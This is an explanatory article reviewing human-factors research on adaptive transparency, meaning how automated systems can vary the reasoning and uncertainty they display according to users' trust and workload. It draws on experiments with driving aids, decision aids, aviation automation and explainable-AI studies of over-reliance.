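# Adapting a system's transparency to its user's trust and workload

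## What does it mean to adapt transparency to trust and workload?

Adaptive transparency is an approach to interface design in which an automated system changes how much of its perception, reasoning and uncertainty it displays, based on estimates of how much its user trusts it and how busy the user is. Research on it comes mostly from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and usually concerns vehicles, military robots and other systems that still need human supervision. The aim is to match the user's trust to what the system can do, without displaying more than the user has time to read.

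A driver-assistance display is a simple example. In *Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation*, Akash, Jain and Misu (2020) studied a car that steers, accelerates and brakes by itself while the driver must keep watching and be ready to take over ("Level 2" on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale). Participants sat in a simulator as the car crossed city intersections, and could brake at any point to take control. In four of the eight drives, an overlay on the road scene drew red boxes around other vehicles and blue boxes around pedestrians; the other four had no overlay. Sixteen people completed the study, and ten of them provided usable eye-tracking data. The researchers used data from those ten to model drivers' trust and workload, then used the model to calculate when a car should switch the boxes on and off. They had not yet tested the switching on drivers,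 so the study illustrates the idea but is not evidence that it works.

Transparency is fixed if the boxes stay on, or off, for a whole drive. It is adaptive if the car switches them automatically based on an estimate of the driver's state. It is adaptable if the driver can switch them with a button, an alternative design that has its own drawbacks.

### What a display can show

The usual definition of transparency comes from *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report. It defines transparency as how well an interface lets an operator understand the intent, performance, future plans and reasoning of an agent, meaning any machine that acts with some independence. By this definition, a controller's transparency depends on what its display conveys, however simple or complicated the controller is. *Agent Transparency,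 Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) notes a nearly opposite use of the word. Some engineers of remote-controlled robots call an interface transparent when the operator stops noticing it and seems to handle the distant scene directly. Adaptive transparency uses the first meaning.

Chen and colleagues sort the information an interface might show into three levels. They borrowed the scheme from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a scene, comprehends what they mean together, and projects what will happen next. Applied to an agent:

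- Level 1 is purpose: the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
- Level 2 is rationale: the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints that shaped them.
- Level 3 is projected outcome: the predicted consequences, the chance of success or failure, and the uncertainty in those predictions.

In software that assigns unmanned vehicles to targets, a dashed line on a map marking a route the operator has yet to approve is Level 1 information. Chen and colleagues describe a Level 2 design in which a vehicle's icon is larger the sooner it can arrive and faded if it lacks the right equipment, so the operator can quickly see why the software recommends something other than the closest vehicle. An estimated probability of success, with a confidence interval, is Level 3 information.

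These levels are aspects of transparency and need not build on one another. An operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, without the reasoning. An adaptive system, however, needs a fixed set of displays ordered by how much they show, so that it can switch between showing more and showing less. Those displays are its transparency levels, and each research group builds its own.

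"High transparency" means different things in different experiments, so a result about it in one does not necessarily apply to another. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020), participants searched simulated buildings for gunmen, and a robot advised them whether to wear light or heavy armour. At low transparency, the robot reported whether it had detected gunmen and recommended the armour. Medium transparency added a bar showing the level of danger its sensors registered, and high transparency added seven thermal images from inside the building. In the driving study, the higher of two levels consisted of the coloured boxes, which the researchers chose to support perception alone. The boxes gave no reasons or predictions, and because they enclosed every visible car and pedestrian, they never exposed a missed detection. Van de Merwe and colleagues report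 that even experimenters who start from the three-level model have disagreed about which information belongs to which level, and that this may explain some of the conflicting results.

### Trust, reliance and workload

Trust is the user's belief that the system will help them reach their goal when the outcome is uncertain, while reliance is something the user does. A driver may distrust the car but leave it in charge because they are tired, or trust it but take over because they enjoy driving. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, separate beliefs, intentions and actions for this reason, and criticise the literature for confusing appropriate trust with appropriate reliance. They cite an early study by Bauhs and Cooke (1994), who reported that information about an expert system helped users calibrate their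 confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. A display may therefore change what users believe about a system without changing what they decide.

Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's actual reliability. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The More You Know*, take this definition from Bonnie Muir's 1987 work and apply it to automated driving. In their driving simulation, the researchers counted a stop more than 15 metres before the line as high reliability, and a stop within 5 metres of the line, or beyond it, as low. A driver with calibrated trust would be at ease with the early stop and wary of the late one. More transparency should therefore not be expected to produce more trust. Chen and colleagues say that trust should fall if the operator understands from the display that the system is unreliable.

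How a user accepts a system's output depends on the kind of system. The armour robot is a decision aid, which makes recommendations and leaves the decision to the person. Acceptance here is called compliance, meaning that the person agrees with a recommendation when the robot gives one. The Level 2 car is an example of action automation, which acts by itself unless the person intervenes, so the driver accepts its output by leaving it in charge. With either system, the user can make two kinds of mistake.

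| System's output | User accepts it | User rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance ("disuse") |
| Wrong | Over-reliance ("misuse") | Appropriate rejection |

Chen and colleagues add a case that is not in the grid, in which the operator rightly overrides a wrong output but replaces it with something that is also wrong. Good calibration does not protect against this error, because it comes from the operator's own judgement of the task.

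Workload is the mental effort a task demands relative to what the person has available. The same set of boxes may therefore be no burden on an empty road but a considerable one at a crowded crossing.

Researchers have long measured trust and workload with questionnaires. For trust, people rate their agreement with statements about the system. For workload, the standard instrument is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), on which people rate how demanding a task was. A system that must react within seconds cannot keep interrupting a driver with a survey, so it has to infer the user's state from behaviour. In the armour experiment, Akash and colleagues used compliance as the sign of trust and response time as the sign of workload, citing earlier work in which slower reactions went together with higher NASA-TLX scores. For the car, the researchers used take-overs to infer trust. To infer workload,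 they tracked the driver's gaze with eye-tracking glasses and treated a more scattered gaze as a sign of high workload.

All of these are rather loose proxies. A slow answer can come from an overloaded participant, a careful one, or a distracted one. The armour experiment ran online, and the researchers discarded the data of 25 of 221 people because they suspected that those with response times above roughly 40 seconds were not paying attention. Gaze is similarly ambiguous. In their driving model, Akash and colleagues assume that trust affects only take-overs and that workload affects only gaze, yet they cite studies in which gaze also varied with trust, and others in which the link between trust and reliance weakened under high workload. They accepted the simplification to keep the model small enough to fit to their data.

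### The loop

An adaptive system repeats four steps. It observes the user, estimates the user's state, chooses a transparency level, and displays it.

At an intersection, the car's sensors detect whether the driver has braked, and the glasses track where the driver is looking. Software combines these observations with its previous estimate to update the probability that the driver's trust is high and the probability that their workload is high. Such a set of probabilities about hidden states is called a belief, and both studies maintain it with a model called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A rule then uses the belief to choose the display. Under the rule that Akash and colleagues calculated, for a car of medium reliability at an intersection without pedestrians, the boxes come on when trust and workload both appear low, and stay off when workload appears high. The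 driver's reaction to the display becomes the next observation.

The rule for choosing transparency must consider the automation's reliability as well as the user's state, because low trust is a problem if the car is driving well but reasonable if it is driving badly. In the driving study, the rule also considers whether pedestrians are present. A system that estimates its own reliability poorly could apply the rule correctly and still push trust in the wrong direction.

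A system can also respond to an overloaded user by changing how much the automation does. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, imagines a robot that monitors its operator's workload and, when the operator has too much to handle, recommends raising its own autonomy until they recover. This changes the operator's work, because they give up some tasks, gain others to supervise, and must at some point take the first set back. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, make the general point that automation changes what people do rather than just taking over from them. Changing the display leaves the division of labour as it was. It also avoids a safety problem raised by Akash and colleagues. A car that changed how it drove to suit its driver's trust would have to remain safe through every change, whereas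 switching boxes on the display on and off does not affect the steering or the brakes. However, a display can do less for an overloaded user, since it can stop adding to their work and perhaps make some of it easier, but cannot take a task away.

### From adaptive automation to adaptive displays

Designers adapted the automation itself before they adapted its transparency. Adaptive automation originally meant shifting tasks between person and machine as the demands of the situation changed during operation. *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) traces the origins of this approach alongside methods for classifying an operator's state. The model of Parasuraman and colleagues let designers describe more precisely what could be shifted. It divides a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, carrying out the action),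 each of which a machine can automate to a different degree.

In the armour study, Akash and colleagues apply this idea to transparency. A decision aid never carries out the action, so one obvious thing left to vary is the information it supplies, raw or processed. They also explain that trust matters most at the later stages, when a machine proposes a decision or takes an action. The result then depends on whether the person goes along with it, and someone who trusts a faulty recommendation makes the same mistake. Help with the earlier stages, acquiring and analysing information, can improve performance even when it is only about 70% reliable.

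Newer work mostly recommends adaptive displays without testing them. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers remotely supervised ships, proposes adjusting the detail, timing and form of explanations to the operational risk and the operator's state. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) reports an experiment on shared autonomy, where a person and a robot jointly control a movement. Displaying the robot's full set of probabilities about what the person intended did not consistently improve coordination or trust any further, and the paper leaves adaptive displays to future research.

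### Why not show everything?

Systems adapt their transparency because information that can correct misplaced trust also takes effort to read. The armour robot's recommendations were right 70% of the time. Seven thermal images let a participant look for gunmen directly and catch a bad recommendation, but examining them took time, and the goal was to finish the mission as fast as possible. For this reason, Chen and colleagues expect workload to rise with the amount of information, though they think that integrated displays, and software that does some of the operator's calculations, could offset part of the increase.

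The conflict is greater when a system automates actions. Someone weighing a recommendation can often spend a few more seconds on it, but a car keeps moving while its driver reads. The driver who most needs correcting may be one who trusts a car that is misjudging a busy crossing, where the driver has the least attention to spare.

It is debatable how severe the conflict is. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments and concluded that transparency showed promise for performance and situation awareness, without adding workload, when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. A plausible reason is that a good display can save users from having to guess what the machine is doing. If this held for every task and display, designers could show everything all the time without estimating the user's trust or workload.

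## What happens when a system always shows more?

Adapting the display is worthwhile only if no single transparency level works best all the time. Experiments on fixed transparency provide evidence on this because they hold the amount of information constant for a session or a single decision and compare how people perform with more and with less.

In most of the 17 studies that Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, people did as well or better when the system showed more. The results varied with what participants had to do with the automation. The reviewers screened 1,575 papers for experiments on safety-critical work that compared degrees of transparency. Nine of the 17 studies were military.

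| Participant's role | Studies | Performance | Situation awareness | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to proposals | 6 | More accurate in three studies, unchanged in one; response times mixed | One study, mixed result | No change |
| Supervises and steps in | 5 | Mostly better | Better or unchanged | Mostly lower |
| Only watches | 6 | One study, no difference | Unclear | Unclear |

Only two studies found higher workload. In one, participants' eyes rested longer on a display with added symbols. In the other, people supervising a simple robot gave higher NASA-TLX ratings, mainly on the physical demand scale. The experimenters suspected that participants counted reading the extra text as physical effort.

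The review tallies findings and does not estimate how large the benefit is. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, and in 12 of the studies the participants were not experts in the simulated work. Experimenters reported their statistics too inconsistently for van de Merwe and colleagues to pool them.

### A decision aid that shows its calculations

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have used the same task repeatedly, which allows a closer look at the size of the benefit. On each mission, a participant chooses which of two uninhabited vehicles to send to a search area. The better choice depends on each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it. The importance of these factors varies between missions, and hazards on the route, such as thunderstorms, change their values. A decision aid called the Recommender does the same calculation and proposes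 a vehicle, but it is sometimes wrong because it has missed a hazard or miscalculated its effect.

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave this task to 193 people, mostly students. Each participant completed 120 missions, with up to 60 seconds per mission. With medium transparency, bar graphs showed the Recommender's final scores for both vehicles. With high transparency, the bars also showed a symbol for each hazard the Recommender had considered and the amount added or subtracted for it. The Recommender's information was accurate on 65% of missions for half the participants and on 90% for the other half.

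People with the fuller display took 13.5 seconds on average to reach a correct decision, compared with 18.0 seconds with the medium one. They also rated their workload lower, at 53.0 compared with 57.6 on the 100-point NASA-TLX. Transparency had a large effect on decision times, accounting for about 15% of their variation, but a small effect on workload, accounting for 2%.

More information probably saved time because it replaced work that participants would otherwise have done. With the fuller display, a missing symbol revealed a missed hazard, whereas participants with the medium display had to redo the sum to find the error. Gegoff and colleagues add that they used icons and graphs, while most earlier experiments, which found slower decisions or no drop in workload, had presented the extra information as text. That fits the robot study in which participants seem to have found the reading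 tiring.

The task favoured the fuller display in one respect. Participants had to choose a vehicle and also state whether the Recommender's information was accurate, and the symbols showed exactly what they needed to check. But the benefit also appeared in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), where 131 students only had to choose a vehicle. They completed 100 missions with the full display and 100 with a sparse one that showed only how the Recommender weighted the three criteria. They had at most 25 seconds per mission, and the advice was right 75% of the time. With the full display they were again faster and reported less workload, and they accepted more of the correct advice.

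### Accepting good advice and catching bad advice

These gains came almost entirely from accepting correct advice. Gegoff and colleagues counted a "hit" when a participant accepted a correct recommendation and correctly judged the information behind it. Hits rose from 88% with medium transparency to 94% with high. With the medium display, participants scored fewer hits when the Recommender was unreliable, but with the high display its reliability made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that transparency prevented under-reliance on an unreliable aid. Their measure is slightly too strict to establish this, because participants who chose the right vehicle but misjudged the information also failed to score a hit.

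Participants were no better at catching wrong advice with the high display than with the medium one. When the Recommender was 90% reliable, they rejected 65% of its wrong recommendations with the high display and 67% with the medium. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people check less when an aid has usually been right, and an explanation can't help people notice an error if they don't examine it. The researchers did not track eye movements, so they could not tell whether participants ignored the explanation or misunderstood it.

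Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no judgements, separates how well people tell good advice from bad and how inclined they are to agree. Let H be the share of correct advice that a user accepts, F the share of wrong advice that they accept, and z the function that converts a proportion into a score on the standard normal curve. Then:

- Sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), is higher when the user discriminates better.
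- Bias, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], is more negative when the user leans towards agreeing.

Suppose a user accepts 88% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice. Their d′ is about 1.7 and their c about −0.33. If a fuller display leads them to accept 94% of the correct advice and still 30% of the wrong, d′ rises to about 2.1 and c falls to about −0.52. The user discriminates better by this measure, agrees more readily, and makes exactly as many mistakes on wrong advice as before. (These figures are invented, but the pattern is the one that the Western Australian researchers keep finding.)

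In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, a paper mainly about letting users choose the level of transparency, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) combined the results of six of the group's experiments. They gave more weight to the more precise experiments and allowed for real differences between them. On average, high transparency brought more hits, higher sensitivity, faster correct decisions, lower workload, and higher ratings for trust and usability. It also made users more biased towards agreeing with the advice and no better at rejecting wrong advice. Including two new experiments with weaker results makes the analysis more credible than one limited to successes. All six experiments used versions of one task, so the analysis shows that the benefit is fairly repeatable on that task but provides little evidence about other work.

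The rise in trust is hard to interpret. In the 2024 experiment, the advice was 75% reliable under both displays, yet students trusted it more when they saw the calculations. This was an improvement only if they trusted it too little without them. Gegoff and colleagues found no effect of transparency on trust. Trust was instead higher for the more reliable Recommender, averaging 3.14 out of 5, compared with 2.30 for the less reliable one.

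In the 2024 experiment, participants who also saw how confident the Recommender was did no better overall than those who didn't. About half the participants saw whether it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, having learned in training that these meant 90% and 60%. When confidence was lower, they rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the correct advice, so their gains on some missions cancelled their losses on others. They also took longer and reported more workload when confidence was lower.

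One reason may be that advice with a 60% chance of being right is still better than a coin toss, so users who become warier of it reject good advice as well as bad. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* contrasts this with a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots used an aid for handling aircraft icing. When that aid reported low confidence, it was right only 25% of the time. Pilots who saw its confidence were less likely to follow bad advice, and some disagreed with the aid whenever its confidence was low. A permanent display of uncertainty is more useful when low confidence means the advice is probably wrong.

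### When the display is one more thing to watch

The Western Australian participants had one job and could give the Recommender their full attention, but pilots usually have several jobs at once. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a November 2025 report from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested 24 Army aviators with an average of about 2,590 flight hours. On one screen, each aviator had to turn off warning lights within five seconds, retune a radio when they heard their call sign, hold a drifting circle on a target, and keep two fuel tanks near a set level.

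Software estimated the aviator's workload from the combination of tasks in progress. When the estimate crossed a threshold, it could take over a task or hand one back. The automation was therefore adaptive, but the transparency was fixed for each ten-minute session. In the "transparent" sessions, a side panel showed the workload estimate for the past ten seconds, a forecast for the next five, the thresholds, and some settings that the aviator could adjust. In the "opaque" sessions, only a row of automation switches remained.

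The researchers also varied how control was handed over. In voluntary handoffs, a switch changed colour to suggest a change and the aviator decided whether to make it, while in forced handoffs the software reassigned the task by itself. Every aviator completed all four combinations.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display raised workload (p = .002, η² = .35). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the display had no effect, and η² is the share of variation that the display accounts for. The handoff method alone had no significant effect on workload (p = .205), but it interacted with transparency (p = .006, η² = .29). Transparency did not reliably change trust (p = .098, η² = .11), but voluntary handoffs raised it (p = .002, η² = .34).

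Situation awareness depended on the display (p = .005, η² = .29), the handoff (p < .001, η² = .58) and their combination (p = .012, η² = .24). The researchers recommend hiding the panel during demanding flight and letting pilots decide when the automation takes over.

The averages in the same report contradict the workload conclusion. The significant result was for a composite of ten measures, including questionnaires, pupil size, heart activity and task scores. Self-rated workload did not differ significantly, either on the NASA-TLX (p = .765) or in the ratings aviators gave every 30 seconds (p = .563). After a correction for multiple comparisons, the display significantly affected only two of the ten measures: a coefficient of multitasking efficiency and the score for putting out warning lights. The researchers had put a minus sign in front of both scores so that a higher number would mean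 more workload. Without the minus signs, both scores were better on average when aviators had the display.

| Average | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score (higher is better) | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| NASA-TLX (higher is more workload) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
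| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The researchers may have overlooked the reversed sign when they interpreted the composite, or the printed averages may be wrong. Until someone resolves this, the study is poor evidence that transparency raises workload.

The situation awareness results have a similar problem. The researchers measured situation awareness by freezing the simulation and asking questions, such as how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt. They state that opaque displays improved both comprehension and projection. Comprehension was somewhat higher without the panel, but projection averaged 0.63 with the panel and about 0.29 without it.

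They also describe the interaction inconsistently. In one summary, they say workload rose only when aviators had the panel and voluntary handoffs. In their conclusion, they say the panel raised workload with forced handoffs as well. No single workload measure showed a significant interaction after correction.

The null result for trust does not have this problem, since scores on neither trust questionnaire changed significantly with the panel. The evidence that voluntary handoffs affected trust is largely how long aviators looked at tasks the software was handling, which the researchers took as a sign of distrust. The software performed most tasks at a level of about 80%, so some of that looking may have been sensible supervision.

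Nuclear control rooms provide better evidence that a fuller display can do harm. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe three simulator experiments with licensed operators by Skraaning and Jamieson (2021). In the first two, the displays showed the automation's activity next to the components it controlled, with further displays for individual controllers and some spoken feedback. Operators responded faster to faults, noticed more deviations, achieved more of their goals, and found the work less complex. In the second experiment, situation awareness also improved when the feedback explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

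In the third experiment, operators monitored an automated agent as it ran a cold start-up of the whole plant. Two additional displays showed the agent's current step, its alerts, and its past and planned actions. With these displays, operators did no better at achieving their goals and reported no change in workload or situation awareness, but they noticed fewer deviations and checked less of the system's information. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators struggled to monitor the plant and the agent at once, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant.

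If that is right, a display can take attention from the task without making users feel busier. Workload ratings would then not reveal the harm, and an adaptive system that used estimated workload to decide when it was showing too much could also fail to detect it.

### What explains the differences

Users' expertise does not seem to determine whether more transparency helps. Skraaning and Jamieson's operators were licensed professionals in all three experiments, and they benefited in two. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also cites studies of experts in automated driving and ship navigation that generally found better performance with more transparency.

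Familiarity with the display may matter more. In the second of their new experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues gave 88 students separate blocks of 50 missions with each kind of display. They found no difference between students with low and high transparency in the first block. By the third and last block, students with high transparency were better at telling good advice from bad, by 0.6 of a standard deviation. The Army aviators were experts at flying, but they had only a short practice run and a ten-minute session with each combination of panel and handoff.

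Having several tasks at once cannot be the whole explanation. Among the studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, people who monitored drones, steered them away from hazards and searched for targets had lower workload when the drones' displays showed more. The nuclear operators in the first two experiments were also running a plant. Tatasciore and colleagues report from earlier work that transparency did not offset the harm done by a concurrent task or by high time pressure. But this does not show that transparency made matters worse, since a display can help a busy person and still leave them performing below their best.

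It is hard to tell from these experiments how time pressure changes the effect of showing more. Showing more still improved vehicle choices under a 25-second limit, but a driver or pilot may have only a few seconds. The Army task had five-second deadlines, but its results are too unclear to show whether the panel helped or hurt.

The best-supported explanation is that a display helps when it does part of the user's task and takes up attention when it adds another task. The Recommender's graph did arithmetic that participants would have had to do or check. The nuclear operators in the first two experiments could see what the automation was doing to a component while looking at that component. The displays in the third experiment described the agent, which operators had to watch in addition to the plant. The Army panel also described the software's assessment of the aviator's workload and didn't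 help with the radio or the fuel. When handoffs were forced, the aviator couldn't use the panel to accept or refuse a change.

Position on the screen probably matters less than this. The first two nuclear experiments also included some dedicated displays, and the Recommender's graph had its own window. The nuclear comparison is an imperfect test too, because the third experiment changed both the display and the kind of automation.

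### Whether one level is enough

A larger benefit in some conditions than in others is not enough reason to adapt transparency. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, high transparency increased hits more when the Recommender was unreliable, but it was not significantly worse than medium transparency in any condition. A designer choosing between the two could therefore keep the high display on. Adapting is worthwhile when the fuller display is better in one state and worse in another.

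The nuclear experiments come closer to showing such a reversal, but the effect varies with the job and the display rather than with the user's state. The sensible response is a better fixed display for the agent. To justify adapting to the user, an experiment would have to show that a display helps a person at one moment and hinders the same person, doing the same task, at another. The general success of high transparency does not rule out such moments, because averages over a whole session can hide them.

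Switching between transparency levels may itself also hurt performance. In the first of their new experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues had 73 students complete 50 missions with low transparency and 50 with high, in random order. High transparency raised hits from 88% to 92% but did not improve discrimination or speed. In the second experiment, which presented each level in a separate block, decisions were faster with high transparency, though the overall test for discrimination was just short of significance (p = .07).

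The researchers suggest that random mixing may have stopped students from settling on a way to use the fuller display. They are not certain, because the first experiment also gave students six seconds to study each mission before the advice appeared, and the second did not. An adaptive display would presumably switch less often than a random one, and for a reason, but its users would still have to work with a changing screen.

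## When does more explanation lead to worse decisions?

More explanation can lead to worse decisions in two ways. In information overload, the user can't take in everything on the display and misses what matters. In explanation-induced over-reliance, the user treats the explanation as a sign that the answer is right and accepts wrong answers they would otherwise have questioned.

Overload and persuasion can both lead someone to accept a wrong answer, so researchers cannot tell the cause from the mistake alone. If overload is the cause, the harm should grow with the amount of information and shrink when something points the user to the important detail. If persuasion is the cause, even a short explanation should make people agree more often with both right and wrong answers. The experiments that best separate the two are several years old and used simple systems: a pricing formula, text classifiers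 and a simulated maze solver.

### The apartment with three bathrooms

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. The four experiments had 3,800 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. Some participants also saw the model's formula. In most of the experiments, the researchers also varied whether the model used all eight facts or only the number of bathrooms and the floor area.

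The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each fact about an apartment by a fixed amount and adds up the results. Each bathroom added $350,000 to the price, however many bedrooms there were. To exploit this weakness, the researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model priced it $700,000 above an otherwise identical apartment with one bathroom. Anyone who could see the formula could work out why the price was too high.

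In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the formula corrected this price less than people who did not (p = .003). The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, had the same result (p < .001). Participants also estimated the price of a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. Those who saw the formula ended up further from the actual sale price, though their estimates were not significantly closer to the model's. People who had no model were more accurate on that apartment than people who had one.

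In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they knew there was a model, then saw the model and revised their estimates. Seeing the formula no longer made them significantly worse at correcting the model's errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that these participants had studied each apartment and noticed the bathrooms before the formula could distract them.

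Another possible reason is that participants in the first two experiments had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. Those who saw the simple formula could guess the inflated price fairly well, and may have stayed close to that guess.

The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, dropped the guessing. For two odd apartments, half the participants saw a message in red saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the message, people who saw the formula again made smaller corrections (p < .001 for both apartments), so the guesses cannot explain the whole effect. With the message, the formula made no significant difference (p = .996 for one apartment and p = .101 for the other), although the second result does not rule out some remaining harm.

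The researchers attribute the harm to information overload, but they did not measure workload or track where people looked. The two-fact formula had only two multipliers and a constant, which is not much to read. They also found no strong evidence that the number of facts in the model affected how well people caught its mistakes, although it should have if overload were the cause. Overload is a better explanation for the results on ordinary apartments. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-fact formula were the worst at predicting the model's output and gave the least accurate price estimates.

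With the odd apartments, people may have been distracted more than overloaded. The two-fact formula drew their attention to bathrooms and floor area, but three bathrooms were strange because of the number of bedrooms.

Persuasion is a less likely explanation. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-fact formula followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-fact model. If the formula had made the model more convincing, the people who saw it should have followed the model more closely.

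### Agreeing with right and wrong answers alike

People followed wrong advice from computers long before that advice came with explanations. Mehrotra and colleagues trace research on the problem to the 1980s, when studies found that users trusted decision aids even when the advice was clearly incorrect. Explanations could reduce or increase this tendency.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this with 1,626 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. The three tasks were judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging book reviews the same way, and answering logical reasoning questions from a Law School Admission Test (LSAT) preparation book. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as a person, at 84% for the reviews and 65% for the LSAT. In many earlier experiments, the AI had been far more accurate than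 the participants, so an explanation could have improved their scores just by persuading them to defer. Bansal and colleagues also paid a bonus for scoring above 90% on the reviews, which nobody could earn by copying the AI.

Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and how confident it was, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the simplest explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's answer. For the LSAT, it was an argument of one or two sentences. About 100 people completed each version of each task.

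On beer reviews, participants were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% of the time when they also saw the simple explanation. The explanation made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other tasks either. But for beer reviews and the LSAT, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the overall averages don't show.

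Simple arithmetic shows how an average can hide this. With H and F again as the shares of right and wrong advice that people accept, two possible answers and an AI that is right 84% of the time:

accuracy = 0.84 × H + 0.16 × (1 − F)

In a hypothetical example, if an explanation raises H by 2 percentage points, F can rise by 10.5 points before accuracy falls. A team could therefore maintain its accuracy while catching far fewer of the AI's errors, which is a bad result wherever those errors are especially harmful.

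The LSAT explanations misled people, perhaps because one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for each wrong option in the same style as the explanations of the right ones. A participant who reads a reasonable argument for whatever the AI recommends learns little about whether the recommendation is right. Highlighted words have a similar problem. Bansal and colleagues describe a review that opens favourably and ends with criticism, where a participant could easily read the highlighted opening and overlook the end.

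Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, participants who saw the simple explanation did 5% better than those who saw only the AI's confidence. Most people could judge these reviews correctly without help, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suspect that people saw the AI make obvious mistakes and relied on it less. The difference between tasks could also come from the particular examples, since the AI's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong on only eight of the 50 reviews in each set and seven of the 20 LSAT questions.

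These results show that explanations can persuade people to accept wrong answers, but they don't show that the mere presence of an explanation is enough, since participants may have read the argument and found it convincing. To separate the effect of an explanation's presence from that of its content, an experiment would need to show people an explanation that gives them little information.

### When checking is worth the effort

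In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people decide whether to check an answer by weighing the effort against the benefit. By this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance when checking the answer with it takes much less effort than doing the task, but won't help if reading it takes as much effort as the task itself.

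Suppose a right answer is worth 10 points and the AI is right 80% of the time. Accepting its answer without looking takes no effort and earns 8 points on average. Solving the problem alone always gives the right answer but costs *s* points of effort. Checking the explanation costs *k* points and always reveals whether the AI is right. If it is wrong, which happens a fifth of the time, the user still has to solve the problem. The three choices are then worth:

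- Accept: 0.8 × 10 = 8
- Solve: 10 − *s*
- Check: 10 − *k* − 0.2*s*

| Situation | Accept | Solve | Check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem (*s* = 1, *k* = 0.9) | 8 | 9 | 8.9 | Solve |
| Hard problem, clear explanation (*s* = 5, *k* = 0.5) | 8 | 5 | 8.5 | Check |
| Hard problem, dense explanation (*s* = 5, *k* = 3) | 8 | 5 | 6 | Accept |
| The same, but a right answer is worth 30 points | 24 | 25 | 26 | Check |

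The numbers are invented to illustrate the argument. On the easy problem, the user does the work with or without an explanation, so the explanation changes nothing. On the hard problem, a clear explanation makes the user check, but a dense one does so only if the answer is valuable enough.

The same arithmetic applies to reliability and workload. If the AI is right 95% of the time, accepting its answer to the hard problem is worth 9.5 points, while checking the clear explanation is worth 9.25. This fits with what Gegoff and colleagues suspect, that people check less when an aid has usually been right. If the user is busy and any effort takes away twice as many points, checking the clear explanation is worth 7 points and accepting is still worth 8. A user who accepts some wrong answers may therefore be using their effort sensibly.

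Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people. Participants looked at a maze with four possible exits, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one of them. The main explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

- **Difficulty:** The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which measured 50 squares by 50. It had no clear effect in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25.
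- **Ease of checking:** Over-reliance was higher when the AI gave its path as written directions ("left, up, right") than when it highlighted the path.
- **Visible errors:** When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version, each with three wrong answers.
- **Reward:** People accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.
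- **Value:** People gave up more pay to have an explanation when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read.

This is good evidence that people respond to costs and benefits, but weaker evidence that explanations do nothing on easier tasks. The estimates for the small and medium mazes were too uncertain to rule out an effect as large as the one in the big mazes.

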